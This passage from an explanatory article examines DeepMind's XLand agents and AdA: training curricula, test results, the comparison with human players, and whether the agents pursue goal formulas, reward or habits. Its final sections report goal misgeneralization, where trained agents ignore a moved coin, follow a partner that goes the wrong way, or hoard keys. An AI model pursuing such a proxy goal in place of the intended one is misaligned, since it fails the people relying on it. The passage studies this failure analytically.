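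$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C$$

where P<sub>S</sub> favours tasks with high estimated regret and P<sub>C</sub> favours tasks whose estimates are old. For AdA, ρ was 0.2. The second term is there because AdA keeps improving, so an old estimate may no longer be accurate.

Hidden rules are a problem for this method because they make some regret unavoidable. In the probe task 3 Spheres Jumbled, holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the player has time to reach only one. A policy that knew the right sphere would always succeed, but an agent new to the task can only guess, so training can't remove the regret on the first trial. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that unavoidable regret can hold back training in general. If the curriculum keeps choosing tasks on which regret can't fall any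 further, learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other tasks.

The AdA team estimated regret from the last trial only, by which point the agent has had a chance to discover the rules. This worked better than using the first trial or an average over trials. The team attributed this to the large prediction errors an agent makes while it explores, even when exploring is the right thing to do. Other researchers have considered regret-based training as a way to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal, but the AdA team used it only to find instructive tasks.

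### Scores on the held-out tasks

The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the single-player AdA earned some reward on the first trial in 88 per cent of the 1,000 test tasks. Scores here are relative to the fine-tuned version of AdA.

| Measure | First trial | Thirteenth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 80 per cent | 40% | 72% |
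| Score at the 20th percentile | 4% | 61% |

On its first attempt, AdA came close to the fine-tuned agent on two tasks in five but earned almost nothing on one in five. More trials improved its results on over 80 per cent of the test tasks and helped most on the difficult ones. The second trial brought a particularly large gain. AdA's learning also worked over 8 and 13 trials, more than it had trained with. But after 13 trials, it still scored 80 per cent or less on more than a quarter of the tasks.

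The researchers also trained a comparison agent in the same way, but with only one trial per episode. Its scores on the first trial matched AdA's. Learning to adapt therefore neither improved nor worsened AdA's first attempts.

AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes, even though it receives the number of remaining trials as an input. An agent that planned ahead might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to learn more about the rules. Bauer and colleagues suggested that extra exploration may not increase the total reward in XLand 2.0, or that training may have discouraged it, since AdA learned from the rewards in every trial and discounted later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 300 steps later, the length of the longest trial, counts only about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training would still encourage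 AdA to remember what happened, because remembering does not reduce reward, but it gave AdA little reason to give up reward for information.

Some of the improvement may come from remembering the terrain and the positions of the objects, because the world returns to the same starting state for each trial. This memory would help an agent even if it could read every rule. The test-set scores combine this kind of learning with rule discovery. The four probe tasks that look identical at the start give clearer evidence of rule discovery.

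The two-player AdA improved with more trials on almost 90 per cent of its test tasks. It had trained on an equal mixture of one-player tasks and two-player tasks in which the players share a goal. In the test, it played with a copy of itself. In the probe task Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, who have to pass three objects across it in a particular order. Pairs of AdA agents got better at this over several trials by coordinating their movements.

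To find out whether the two copies were helping each other, Bauer and colleagues selected the 216 two-player test tasks that one player could solve alone. Pairs of AdA agents scored much higher on these than AdA did with a partner that acted at random, both on the first trial and later. The researchers concluded that the agents were dividing the work. That is plausible, but a random partner can also knock objects out of reach or trigger a rule that destroys them, so interference may explain some of the difference.

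### Three trials of Wrong Pair Disappears

In Wrong Pair Disappears, two hidden rules determine whether the player gets the black cube it needs. The rules involve three kinds of object, A, B and C. If A touches B, they turn into the black cube, but if C touches B, both disappear. Visibility is limited, and the player can drop from ledges but not climb back up. Each trial lasts 20 seconds.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* follows AdA through one three-trial episode:

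- In the first trial, AdA tries out objects and ends up in a dead end. Its score is 0.
- In the second, it combines the right pair and gets hold of the black cube before time runs out, for a score of 13.
- In the third, it follows a more efficient route to the same solution and scores 16.

A score of 13 means AdA held the cube for less than two seconds, so it spent nearly all of the second trial finding and combining the objects. The later rise to 16 is small, but AdA had already discovered the rule by then and could improve only its route.

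One episode is weak evidence, since an agent that picked pairs at random might also fail once and then succeed. According to the project website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the recordings show common patterns of behaviour, but AdA doesn't act this way every time. The averages are more convincing, because the researchers ran each probe task 50 times for each number of trials. AdA's average last-trial score on Wrong Pair Disappears rose as it got more trials, which would not have happened if it had guessed afresh in every trial. With eight trials, its score came close to that of the fine-tuned agent.

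Bauer and colleagues describe this behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". The scores show that AdA uses what happened in earlier trials to take advantage of a rule it wasn't told, but they don't show that it represents anything like a hypothesis. AdA could produce the same pattern of scores by avoiding combinations that failed and repeating those that worked.

### The comparison with human players

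Bauer and colleagues claimed that AdA adapts on a human timescale, and they tested this by having 100 people play the 30 single-player probe tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. Each player then attempted every probe task once, and each attempt consisted of one, two, three, five or eight trials.

Players remember the tasks they have done, so nobody could repeat a task with a different number of trials. Each player got the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart, to even out the effect of lessons from earlier tasks. Technical problems cut short 3.4 per cent of the 3,000 episodes, which left an average of 19.3 results, and at least 17, for each combination of task and number of trials.

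The human players and AdA played under different conditions. The humans saw images with about 70 times as many pixels, and they had unlimited time before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules. But some reported occasional lag in their network connection to the game servers, and the researchers thought this might have lowered the human scores.

They therefore presented the results in two ways. The first again uses the fine-tuned agent as the reference, and by this measure the median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more trials. The second divides each group's scores by that group's own best, which removes any constant advantage in control or connection speed. These invented numbers show how the two measures differ.

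| Trials | Group A | Group B | Group A, relative to its best | Group B, relative to its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Group A scores higher throughout, but the last two columns compare only how quickly each group approaches its own best score. In the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the calculation also subtracts each group's lowest score so that both curves start from zero. AdA's rescaled curve was above the human players' curve, so AdA approached its best score at least as quickly as they approached theirs.

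The rescaled comparison doesn't measure how good that best score is, so an agent that levelled off early at a poor score would look like a fast learner. The first measure accounts for the level of performance, but lag may have affected it. Together, the two measures support the claim that AdA needs about as many attempts as people do to improve on tasks like these.

Results also varied between tasks, which the median doesn't show. On most tasks, both AdA and the human players improved, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The players solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including "Spacer Tool". AdA solved "Small Workstation, All Rules Visible", which the players couldn't, probably because it requires very precise handling of objects on a high plateau.

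"Human timescale" refers only to the minutes AdA needs for a new task. At 7.5 decisions per second, its 100 billion steps of training amount to more than 400 years of play. The human players had 23 practice tasks, plus whatever they already knew about objects and games.

### What made AdA generalize better

The researchers varied AdA's training in further experiments. Most of these used a simpler curriculum called no-op filtering, adapted from the 2021 project. It runs AdA and an idle policy ten times each on a proposed task. AdA trains on the task only if its own scores vary, differ from the idle policy's and aren't already high too often.

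Bauer and colleagues warn readers not to compare scores directly between experiments, because the settings changed from one to the next.

| Experiment | Parameters | Task pool | Curriculum | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main single-player results | 353 million | 25 billion | Prioritised level replay | 100 billion |
| Type of memory | 76 million | 25 billion | No-op filtering | 50 billion |
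| Size of network | 41 to 533 million | 25 billion | No-op filtering | 75 billion |
| Length of memory | 76 million | 200 million | No-op filtering | 25 billion |
| Size of task pool | 76 and 175 million | 200 million and 25 billion | No-op filtering | 25 billion |
| Longer episodes | 76 million | 200 million | No-op filtering | 50 billion |

If an agent in the memory-length experiment scores lower than the main AdA, for example, the cause could be its smaller network, smaller task pool or shorter training. Only comparisons within an experiment isolate the effect of a change. Each of these agents also came from a single training run. The researchers justified this by training one version of AdA five times from different random starting points and finding that its scores hardly differed.

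Attention made the largest qualitative difference. A recurrent network without it failed to adapt across trials, while one with attention recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. A longer memory also helped, even when the shorter one should already have held the whole episode. Scores on five-trial episodes, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. The network apparently cannot use as much of the past as its memory theoretically covers.

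Both curricula did much better than choosing training tasks at random, on first attempts as well as later ones. Prioritised level replay did best, particularly in tests with many trials. Under both methods, the training tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selects for complexity directly.

Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps. The gain was greatest in tests with many trials and on the tasks where AdA did worst. But each step takes more computation in a larger network. When the researchers gave every network the same total computation, performance peaked at 141 million parameters. They suspected this was partly because their software ran large networks inefficiently while the agent was playing. When they counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks still scored higher.

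The effect of task pool size is the most relevant to generalization. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, again with the clearest gains on the tasks where they did worst. The larger of the two networks benefited more, so Bauer and colleagues suggested that large networks are especially prone to overfitting, or learning the details of the training tasks at the expense of what carries over to new ones.

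Neither agent could have played more than a small part of its pool. No-op filtering runs each accepted task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps cover at most about 11 million tasks. However, the agent with the smaller pool would have met the same games in different worlds more often. If the curriculum drew on all games equally, each game could appear in about 220 training tasks in the smaller pool, but only about 22 in the larger one. An agent that keeps meeting the same games can learn their particular rules, but with ten times as many games, it gains more from learning a general way to discover rules.

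Variety in the terrain seems to matter too. Bauer and colleagues trained some agents only in an empty room, with 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks similar. These agents did worse as their networks grew beyond 112 million parameters, while agents trained in varied worlds kept improving with network size up to at least 175 million. But the two groups had different teachers and test sets, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of terrain.

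### Longer episodes

AdA agents trained on episodes of one to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. In the last experiment, the researchers lengthened the training episodes to as many as 24 trials and extended the memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps. They avoided extra computation by using a small recurrent network to summarise recent events and storing only every fourth summary.

Agents with both longer training episodes and a longer memory kept improving throughout episodes of more than 30 minutes. Longer training episodes helped even with the original memory, but a longer memory did not help agents that had trained on only six trials. An agent apparently has to practise learning over many trials before it can benefit from a longer memory. AdA's way of learning therefore comes from its training, and it generalizes to longer episodes only up to a point.

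### Learning from a demonstration

The researchers also tested whether AdA could use another agent's experience. A fine-tuned teacher controlled the avatar during the first trial while AdA received the usual observations, so its memory filled as if it had played the trial itself. AdA, which had never encountered an expert's demonstration in training, then took over.

Across the 30 single-player probe tasks, AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one for every number of trials, although AdA didn't fully match the teacher. A demonstration lowered its score on only one task. In the task Same Signature: Match Colours, AdA normally has to experiment to find out which objects to combine, but after a demonstration it combined the right ones immediately and got a perfect score.

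AdA had more trouble with longer solutions. On tasks that require three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to experimenting. It also gained nothing from the demonstration on a task with a long winding route, probably because the full demonstration didn't fit in its memory. Irreversible Production also requires three rules, but the objects for the last one lie close together, and AdA solved it optimally after watching the demonstration.

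In the Small Workstation tasks, AdA knocked objects out of place after it took over from the teacher. The teacher had never faced those situations, so remembering the demonstration was of little use. The researchers also tried a few human demonstrations, with similarly mixed results.

Since AdA still received its goal as a formula, its gains don't show whether it could have inferred the goal from the teacher's behaviour.

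## What do the results show about the goals the agents were pursuing?

An agent that succeeds on a held-out task has made its formula true, but its score doesn't reveal what it was trying to do. At least three accounts fit the same success:

- On the goal-following account, the agent tries to make the stated formula true.
- On the reward-seeking account, it tries to get reward, and it uses the formula only as information about where reward comes from.
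- On the habit account, it has no aim of either kind. The objects and relations in the formula trigger routines, such as walking to a named object or carrying one named object to another.

Suppose the goal is near(black pyramid, yellow sphere) and the agent starts in an unfamiliar world with the two objects apart. All three accounts predict that it will carry the pyramid to the sphere and earn reward, so a high score on tasks like this isn't evidence for one account over the others. Their predictions differ only when a routine fails to satisfy the formula, or when the reward comes from something other than satisfying it.

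| Situation | Goal-following | Reward-seeking | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pyramid and sphere are apart | Brings them together | Brings them together | Brings them together |
| They are already together at the start | Leaves them alone | Leaves them alone | May pick one up and separate them |
| The usual routine doesn't satisfy the formula | Tries something else | Tries something else | Repeats the routine or gives up |
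| Reward comes from holding a purple cube instead | Brings the pyramid and sphere together | Holds the cube, if it can find out that this pays | Brings the pyramid and sphere together |

The experiments can provide evidence against the view that the agents were following simple habits, but not against every possible collection of habits, because more complex habits are harder to distinguish from pursuing a goal. For example, an agent with one routine for checking whether the formula is true and another for rearranging objects when it isn't would behave as if it were pursuing the goal in nearly every task.

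Habit is a plausible explanation for the 2021 agent's behavior because of how DeepMind trained it. In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2021) pointed out that no part of the training algorithm directly predicts what the environment or an opponent will do. The algorithm mostly learns which actions to take in which situations. OpenAI Five, a game-playing program trained by a similar method, seemed to anticipate its opponents' moves, but 1a3orn thought it had simply met many similar situations before.

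### A new goal halfway through the game

In training, the 2021 agent kept the same goal for a whole game. Stooke and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes partway through. They took 500 test tasks with single-predicate goals and extended each game from 900 steps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps and a different one for the rest, and only the last 900 steps counted. The co-players stood idle.

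For comparison, the researchers ran the same agent with its memory wiped when the goal changed, as if it were starting a new game with the second goal. The two versions had almost exactly the same normalised scores, so the agent switched to the new goal with no measurable loss in performance.

This is good evidence that the current formula controls what the agent does. An agent that always chased a favourite kind of object, or settled on a target early and stuck to it, would have done worse than the version with no memory. But all three accounts predict the result, because the reward changed along with the formula, and a formula that names new objects would also trigger new routines. These short goals are also the ones the agent is most likely to have practised in training.

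### Switching, building and rearranging

Stooke and colleagues also describe three episodes in which the 2021 agent did more than walk to a named object.

In the first example, the goal has three options of one predicate each. One option is to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, and another is to put it near a yellow sphere. At the start, the agent can see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere. Its network estimates future reward for the whole goal and for each option separately. At first, the estimate for the whole goal is closest to the estimate for the orange floor option. When the sphere comes into view about 2.5 seconds into the game, the estimate for the sphere option jumps, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.

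An agent that always took the pyramid to the first suitable place it saw would have continued to the floor. However, the network's design partly explains the switch, because its goal-attention module processes each option separately and favours the one with the highest estimate. 1a3orn therefore found the behaviour much less impressive than it looks, and complained that the network could not accept a goal such as "(A or B) and (C or D)". A reader replied that the same goal can be written as four options joined by "or". 1a3orn agreed but said the real problem was that "or" is built deep into the network, so it is misleading to think of the agent as receiving its goals in a language.

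The agent had to learn the estimates themselves, and the built-in structure doesn't force them to be consistent. A goal with several options should be worth at least as much as its best option, and the agent's estimates met this condition about 90 per cent of the time on goals with two or three options.

In the second episode, the agent must get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, and no ramp leads up to it. The world generator never produced such a layout in training. The agent first moves around the raised block, then starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent uses its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place. The pyramid comes into view, the network's estimate of future reward rises sharply, and the agent walks up the slab to the pyramid.

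The freezing and climbing are well suited to the goal, but the throwing may not have been an attempt to build anything. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent might have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or might have learned to move objects around when it hasn't found a better way to reach the goal. DeepMind also said in its announcement that intentions are hard to pinpoint in XLand and that such behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently.

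The third episode is the most useful for telling the accounts apart. The agent is in a large open room with three cubes and has this goal:

near(black cube, purple cube) and near(yellow cube, purple cube) and not(near(black cube, yellow cube))

The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle and the other two far enough apart. Only one of the eight combinations of truth values gives reward, and far fewer than one in eight of the possible physical arrangements do.

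The agent begins by bringing the cubes together, as it would if it were following a simple habit. At about ten seconds it looks at the cubes, with the yellow and black ones too close to each other, and starts to rearrange them. It repeats this many times. At about 50 seconds it happens on an arrangement that satisfies the formula, looks at the cubes again and stops moving them.

Goal-following and reward-seeking both explain why the agent broke up its first arrangement but kept the last, while a habit of gathering named objects doesn't. However, the network's estimate of future reward stayed low even after the agent stopped, which fits both explanations less well. The estimate should have risen if the network had fully registered that the formula was true and likely to stay true. This is also a single episode, so the agent may have stopped at the right moment partly by luck.

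### Playing against earlier versions

To study how the agent treats other players, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent during its training. They played each version against itself and every other version, running each of the 169 pairings in 1,000 worlds. The agent had never trained against any of these versions.

Later versions of the agent played hide and seek better in both roles, and the hiders and seekers improved in turns. Hide and seek was not among the training games, but the agent had trained on games in which its goal was to see another player who had a different goal. Stooke and colleagues infer that it learned the skills in those games.

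In a second game, the agent could place either of two spheres on a floor, while the other player wanted one of the spheres on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the agent's floor, so the only reason to prefer one was to avoid a conflict. Versions of the agent with more training chose the uncontested sphere more often, although this did not necessarily earn them more reward in this game.

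The preference for avoiding conflict looks like a habit that was rewarded elsewhere in training, because it brings no extra reward. Goal-following can also explain it. Versions that did not avoid conflict received less and less reward as their opponents improved, so leaving the contested sphere alone may be the best way to satisfy the formula against a strong opponent.

The third game was a version of Chicken, a standard problem in game theory in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate the other. When the agent played a copy of itself, it cooperated more as training went on. Against very early versions of itself, it dominated more. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation works only if both players are capable of it. Each player had its own formula to satisfy, and cooperating with an equally strong player may just have been a better way to do that, so these results don't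 show that the agent cared about its partner's reward.

### What the network represents

A few episodes can mislead, so Stooke and colleagues also looked for signs of success inside the network. They recorded its internal states over 30,000 games, with tasks drawn evenly from the test set. They used a Kohonen network to arrange these states on a flat map, placing similar states close together, without giving it any information about what the states meant. They then checked whether states that shared a property, such as "the agent is holding an object", clustered on the map.

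They measured this by guessing the property from a state's position alone and calculating the balanced accuracy of the guesses:

$$\text{BAC}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right]$$

TP and FN are the shares of states where the property holds and the guess is right (TP) or wrong (FN). TN and FP are the corresponding shares where the property doesn't hold. Suppose the property holds in 100 states out of 1,000. Guessing "false" every time would be right 90 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent, because it gets every true case wrong. The researchers counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 80 per cent.

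By this standard, the network represents whether the agent is in a rewarding state. It also represents whether the agent is both in a rewarding state and correctly predicting every predicate in the option that is currently true. But no part the researchers examined represents the truth of all the predicates in the goal, including those in other options. The agent seems to keep track of little beyond the option it is working on.

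These results make it much less likely that the agent stopped at the right time in the cube puzzle by pure luck, since the network distinguishes success from failure across the whole test set. They can't show whether the agent is following the goal or seeking reward, because in XLand the formula is true in exactly the states where the agent earns reward. A map of internal states shows only that the network contains this information. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers would have to alter the relevant part of the network and see whether the behaviour changes.

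### Why it matters that the agent stopped

An agent that can observe its reward can solve the cube puzzle by shuffling the cubes until it gets a reward and then keeping still, without understanding the formula. The 2021 agent's policy had no reward input, so it had to judge success from what it saw. 1a3orn thought this made the agent's successes at least slightly more impressive.

However, DeepMind trained one component of the network, the predicate classifier, to recognise true predicates by correcting its predictions against the state of the simulation. The agent therefore didn't have to work out from reward alone what "near" looks like. 1a3orn wrote that this "feels like cheating" and that this kind of training would be impossible with a sufficiently rich goal language. A commenter on *DeepMind: Generally Capable Agents Emerge from Open-Ended Play*, a LessWrong post by the AI forecaster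 Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), made the related objection that recognising when a goal has been met is fairly easy, since XLand's own handwritten code does it to calculate the reward. The commenter argued that planning how to meet the goal is harder, and that on some tasks the agent seemed to be trying vaguely relevant things at random.

Both objections weaken the evidence but don't remove it. The classifier deals with one predicate at a time, so in the cube puzzle the agent still had to combine three of the classifier's predictions, one of them negated, and leave the cubes alone only when the combination was right. The agent learned to keep still from reward, not from the classifier's training, because moving objects when the formula is true risks making it false.

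The stopping is therefore evidence that the network's estimate of whether the formula is true guides the agent's behaviour. It is weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have produced this ability, and no evidence about whether the agent tries to make the formula true for its own sake or as a sign of reward.

### AdA could follow the reward

AdA receives its previous reward as an input, so it may stop at a satisfied goal only because it is getting reward there. Once it has earned reward in the purple-cube game, it might do just as well in later trials if the researchers removed the goal formula. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* explains that training also teaches AdA to predict its rewards up to four steps ahead. Its network therefore has to represent reward in some form, which makes reward-seeking possible, but AdA could predict reward without pursuing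 it.

AdA's first attempts are more informative because, until it earns some reward, the formula is its only direct information about the goal. AdA scored above 80 per cent on the first trial in 40 per cent of the test tasks, which left little time for random trial and error, so it very probably reads the formula. But it had almost certainly practised each of those goals in training, and XLand 2.0 gives reward if and only if the goal is satisfied. Training would therefore have reinforced following the formula and seeking reward equally.

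### Separating the formula from the reward

Researchers could test AdA by giving it a formula and rewarding it for something else. Suppose the formula is hold(me, purple cube), but AdA earns reward only while it holds a yellow sphere. An episode has five trials of 300 steps, both objects are present at the start of each trial, and AdA needs 100 steps to reach either one. The three accounts make these predictions:

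| Account | First trial | Each later trial | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-following | Holds the cube for 200 steps | Holds the cube for 200 steps | 0 |
| Reward-seeking | Tries the cube, earns nothing, searches and finds the sphere with 50 steps left | Holds the sphere for 200 steps | 50 + 4 × 200 = 850 |
| Habit | Holds the cube for 200 steps | Holds the cube for 200 steps | 0 |

A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because a reward-seeking agent that never tried the sphere would also get zero. To address this, an expert could control the avatar in the first trial, as in the demonstration experiments, and hold the sphere, so that AdA's memory would contain both the action and the reward. If AdA then went back to the cube in the second trial, it would be following the formula over a reward it had the information to obtain.

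Switching to the sphere would suggest that the agent was pursuing reward, but wouldn't prove it. In training, reward always meant that the formula was true. An agent whose only goal was to make the formula true might therefore rely on the reward rather than on what it observed, especially if it couldn't see the objects well.

The mismatch doesn't show whether AdA is following the goal or a habit, since it would hold the cube either way. Telling these apart requires a task in which the habit would work against the goal. For example, the goal could be for two objects to be near each other when they already start close together. An agent following the goal would leave them in place, but one with a habit of picking up objects named in the goal might move one away. The researchers would need to repeat this test with many relations and objects, since training could have produced a separate habit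 for any one of them.

Researchers would learn nothing about the 2021 agent from the same mismatch. Its policy can't observe reward and its weights are fixed during a test, so it would behave identically whatever the researchers rewarded. To learn about this agent's goals, they would need the formula and the reward to differ during training.

Something close to this happened in the first two generations. Stooke and colleagues trained those agents with "self reward-play", which rewards an agent for making its goal true, then for making it false, then for making it true again. They did this to encourage exploration. If r<sub>t</sub> is the ordinary reward at step t, the agent instead received

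$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

An agent that satisfies its goal at step 10 and keeps it satisfied gets about 890 units of ordinary reward over a game, but only 1 unit of self reward-play. An agent that switches the goal between satisfied and unsatisfied every 10 steps gets about 450 units of ordinary reward and 90 of self reward-play. Since the agents always received a single goal for the whole game, the formula they saw apparently stayed the same through these switches.

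The second generation's best agent earned some reward on most test tasks, but its median normalised score was only 79 per cent. Third-generation agents, trained on ordinary reward, quickly overtook it. This fits the idea that an agent's response to a formula comes from its training and not from the formula itself. But it isn't the missing test, because the reward still depended on the formula and the scores don't show directly whether the early agents went back and forth. The final agent also learned from ordinary reward, which again matched the formula.

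### How alignment writers interpreted the results

Kokotajlo called the 2021 results "a somewhat big deal", a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Step Closer to General AI* (2021). After reading the details, he described the agent as "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence), comparing it to the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. He expected an equivalent of the far more capable GPT-3 after two more papers and much more computing power.

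The commenter who thought recognising goals was easy also objected that the laws of physics in XLand never changed and that the goal language was limited to combinations of fixed statements. Kokotajlo replied that humans also evolved under one set of physical laws. He offered to bet that agents with networks ten times larger, trained for ten times longer, would cope fairly well with goals in first-order logic, which can express ideas like "all" and "some". The commenter answered that people still have to learn a great deal about how the world works, such as how different metals behave.

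AdA partly answers the objection about physics, because it can discover hidden production rules that change what happens when objects touch. It doesn't settle the proposed bet, because XLand 2.0 made the goals simpler, so even a larger network trained on it was never given a goal containing "all".

Another commenter said the agents seemed to use their instructions only as information about how to get reward, and concluded that this kind of training would not make agents corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from people. As a remedy, the commenter proposed adding assistants to XLand that would have to infer another agent's reward from its behaviour. The commenter was right that the formula was useful in training because it predicted reward. But that would also be true if the agents ended up pursuing the formula itself, so the conclusion needs evidence that the XLand tests don't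 provide.

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in his newsletter *Building agents that know how to experiment* (2021) that, as a first approximation, an agent copes with changes in some feature of its tasks if and only if that feature varied in training. XLand varied the worlds and the goals, so the agent copes with new worlds and with new goals of a similar kind. Shah predicted that it would fail at goals outside XLand's goal language, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", and in any environment that didn't closely resemble XLand. He thought it had learned general strategies for a particular class of games rather than for solving problems.

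If a world contains one pyramid of each colour, the language can express the instruction in Shah's example by joining three "near" predicates with "and". It can't express "all" in general, which would also cover a world with five pyramids.

A reader agreed with Shah but still found the progress impressive. In 2017, the reader said, it was notable when an agent learned ten games and lost some performance on new ones, while this agent generalized across a few million related games. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post disagreed with Shah's pessimism about other environments. The commenter was struck that the agent moved the relevant objects around when it had no better strategy and stopped as soon as something worked. They expected such strategies to carry over to other physical environments after some further training. Stooke and colleagues found that further training quickly improved the agent's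 scores on hand-written XLand tasks, but those tasks share XLand's physics and goal language, so the finding doesn't settle whether the strategies would carry over to other environments.

### Supplied goals and goals fixed by training

Many agents never receive a statement of their goal. Their designers reward them for one thing throughout training, and whatever the agents learn to pursue is stored in their weights. The XLand agents' success at following supplied goal formulas is limited evidence about such agents, because varying the formula in training removes many of the proxies an agent could learn to pursue instead of the intended goal.

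Suppose the goal is near(me, X), where X is equally likely to be a black, purple or yellow sphere. An agent that ignores the formula and always runs to the purple sphere reaches the right object in only one game in three. To do better, it has to use the formula. Now suppose the goal is always near(me, purple sphere), and that the sphere is always on the highest platform and is the only purple object. Going to the purple sphere, going to anything purple and climbing to the highest platform all earn full reward. Nothing in the agent's input or reward favours the first over the other two.

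But the XLand agents also had to learn from reward what to do with a formula, because it describes a state of the world without instructing the agent to bring it about. In that respect, they are like an agent that is never told its goal. Shah's principle about variety applies here too. The formula varied across hundreds of thousands of games, so the agents learned to respond to new formulas. But the reward matched the formula in every game the final agent and AdA trained on, so their training gave them no reason to prefer one to the other.

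## Why did other trained agents learn the wrong goal?

In the two best-known cases of goal misgeneralization, the agent was never told its goal, and pursuing an easier goal earned the same reward throughout training. One agent ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, and the other followed a guide to the wrong places.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 units for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring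 the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how a model can learn a wrong goal.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared their agent with a simple policy that only moves or jumps right, choosing between the two at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, and the simple policy got it 55.50 per cent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards, not because it was looking for the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

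Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of its network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The agent's actions therefore suggested that its proxy goal was moving right, while its predictions suggested that it was reaching the wall. This is a reason for caution about the 2021 agent too, since Stooke and colleagues relied partly on its reward predictions to interpret its behaviour.

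When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the tests. Raising the percentage improved the results further.

### A guide that goes the wrong way

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied MEDAL-ADR, an agent that DeepMind had trained in a 3D world to learn by watching others. It had to visit a set of coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from one episode to the next. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. The agent could find the order by trial and error, but training often included a partner that visited the spheres correctly. The agent learned to follow this partner and, because the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, to remember the order.

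Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, repeatedly lost reward, and did far worse than a random policy. It could still find its way around obstacles, so this was not a capability failure. For comparison, the researchers caused a capability failure by turning the agent's view upside down, which left it stuck near the top of the map. This hurt its score less, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

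MEDAL-ADR receives its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following its partner. But the partner was never wrong in training, so the agent never needed to check the partner against the reward. AdA's formula was also always correct in training, so although AdA learned to give up on combinations of objects that didn't work, it may not have learned to give up on a formula.

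### Two goals with the same reward

In every CoinRun training level, an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed for the end of the level, so training could not favour pursuing the coin.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose that two goals have the same optimal policies on every training input, but that on some new input every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly by the first. An agent that competently pursues the second goal everywhere also behaves optimally for the first goal throughout training, so training for the first goal could produce this agent. On the new input, it would pursue the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

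Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it is simpler or because it gives more frequent feedback. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was nearly always useful. Collecting keys didn't match the reward perfectly, but it was close enough for the agent to learn it as a goal. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

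Short training episodes can also hide the difference between two goals. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns reward for apples and loses it when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so it learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

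### Which coincidences does XLand break?

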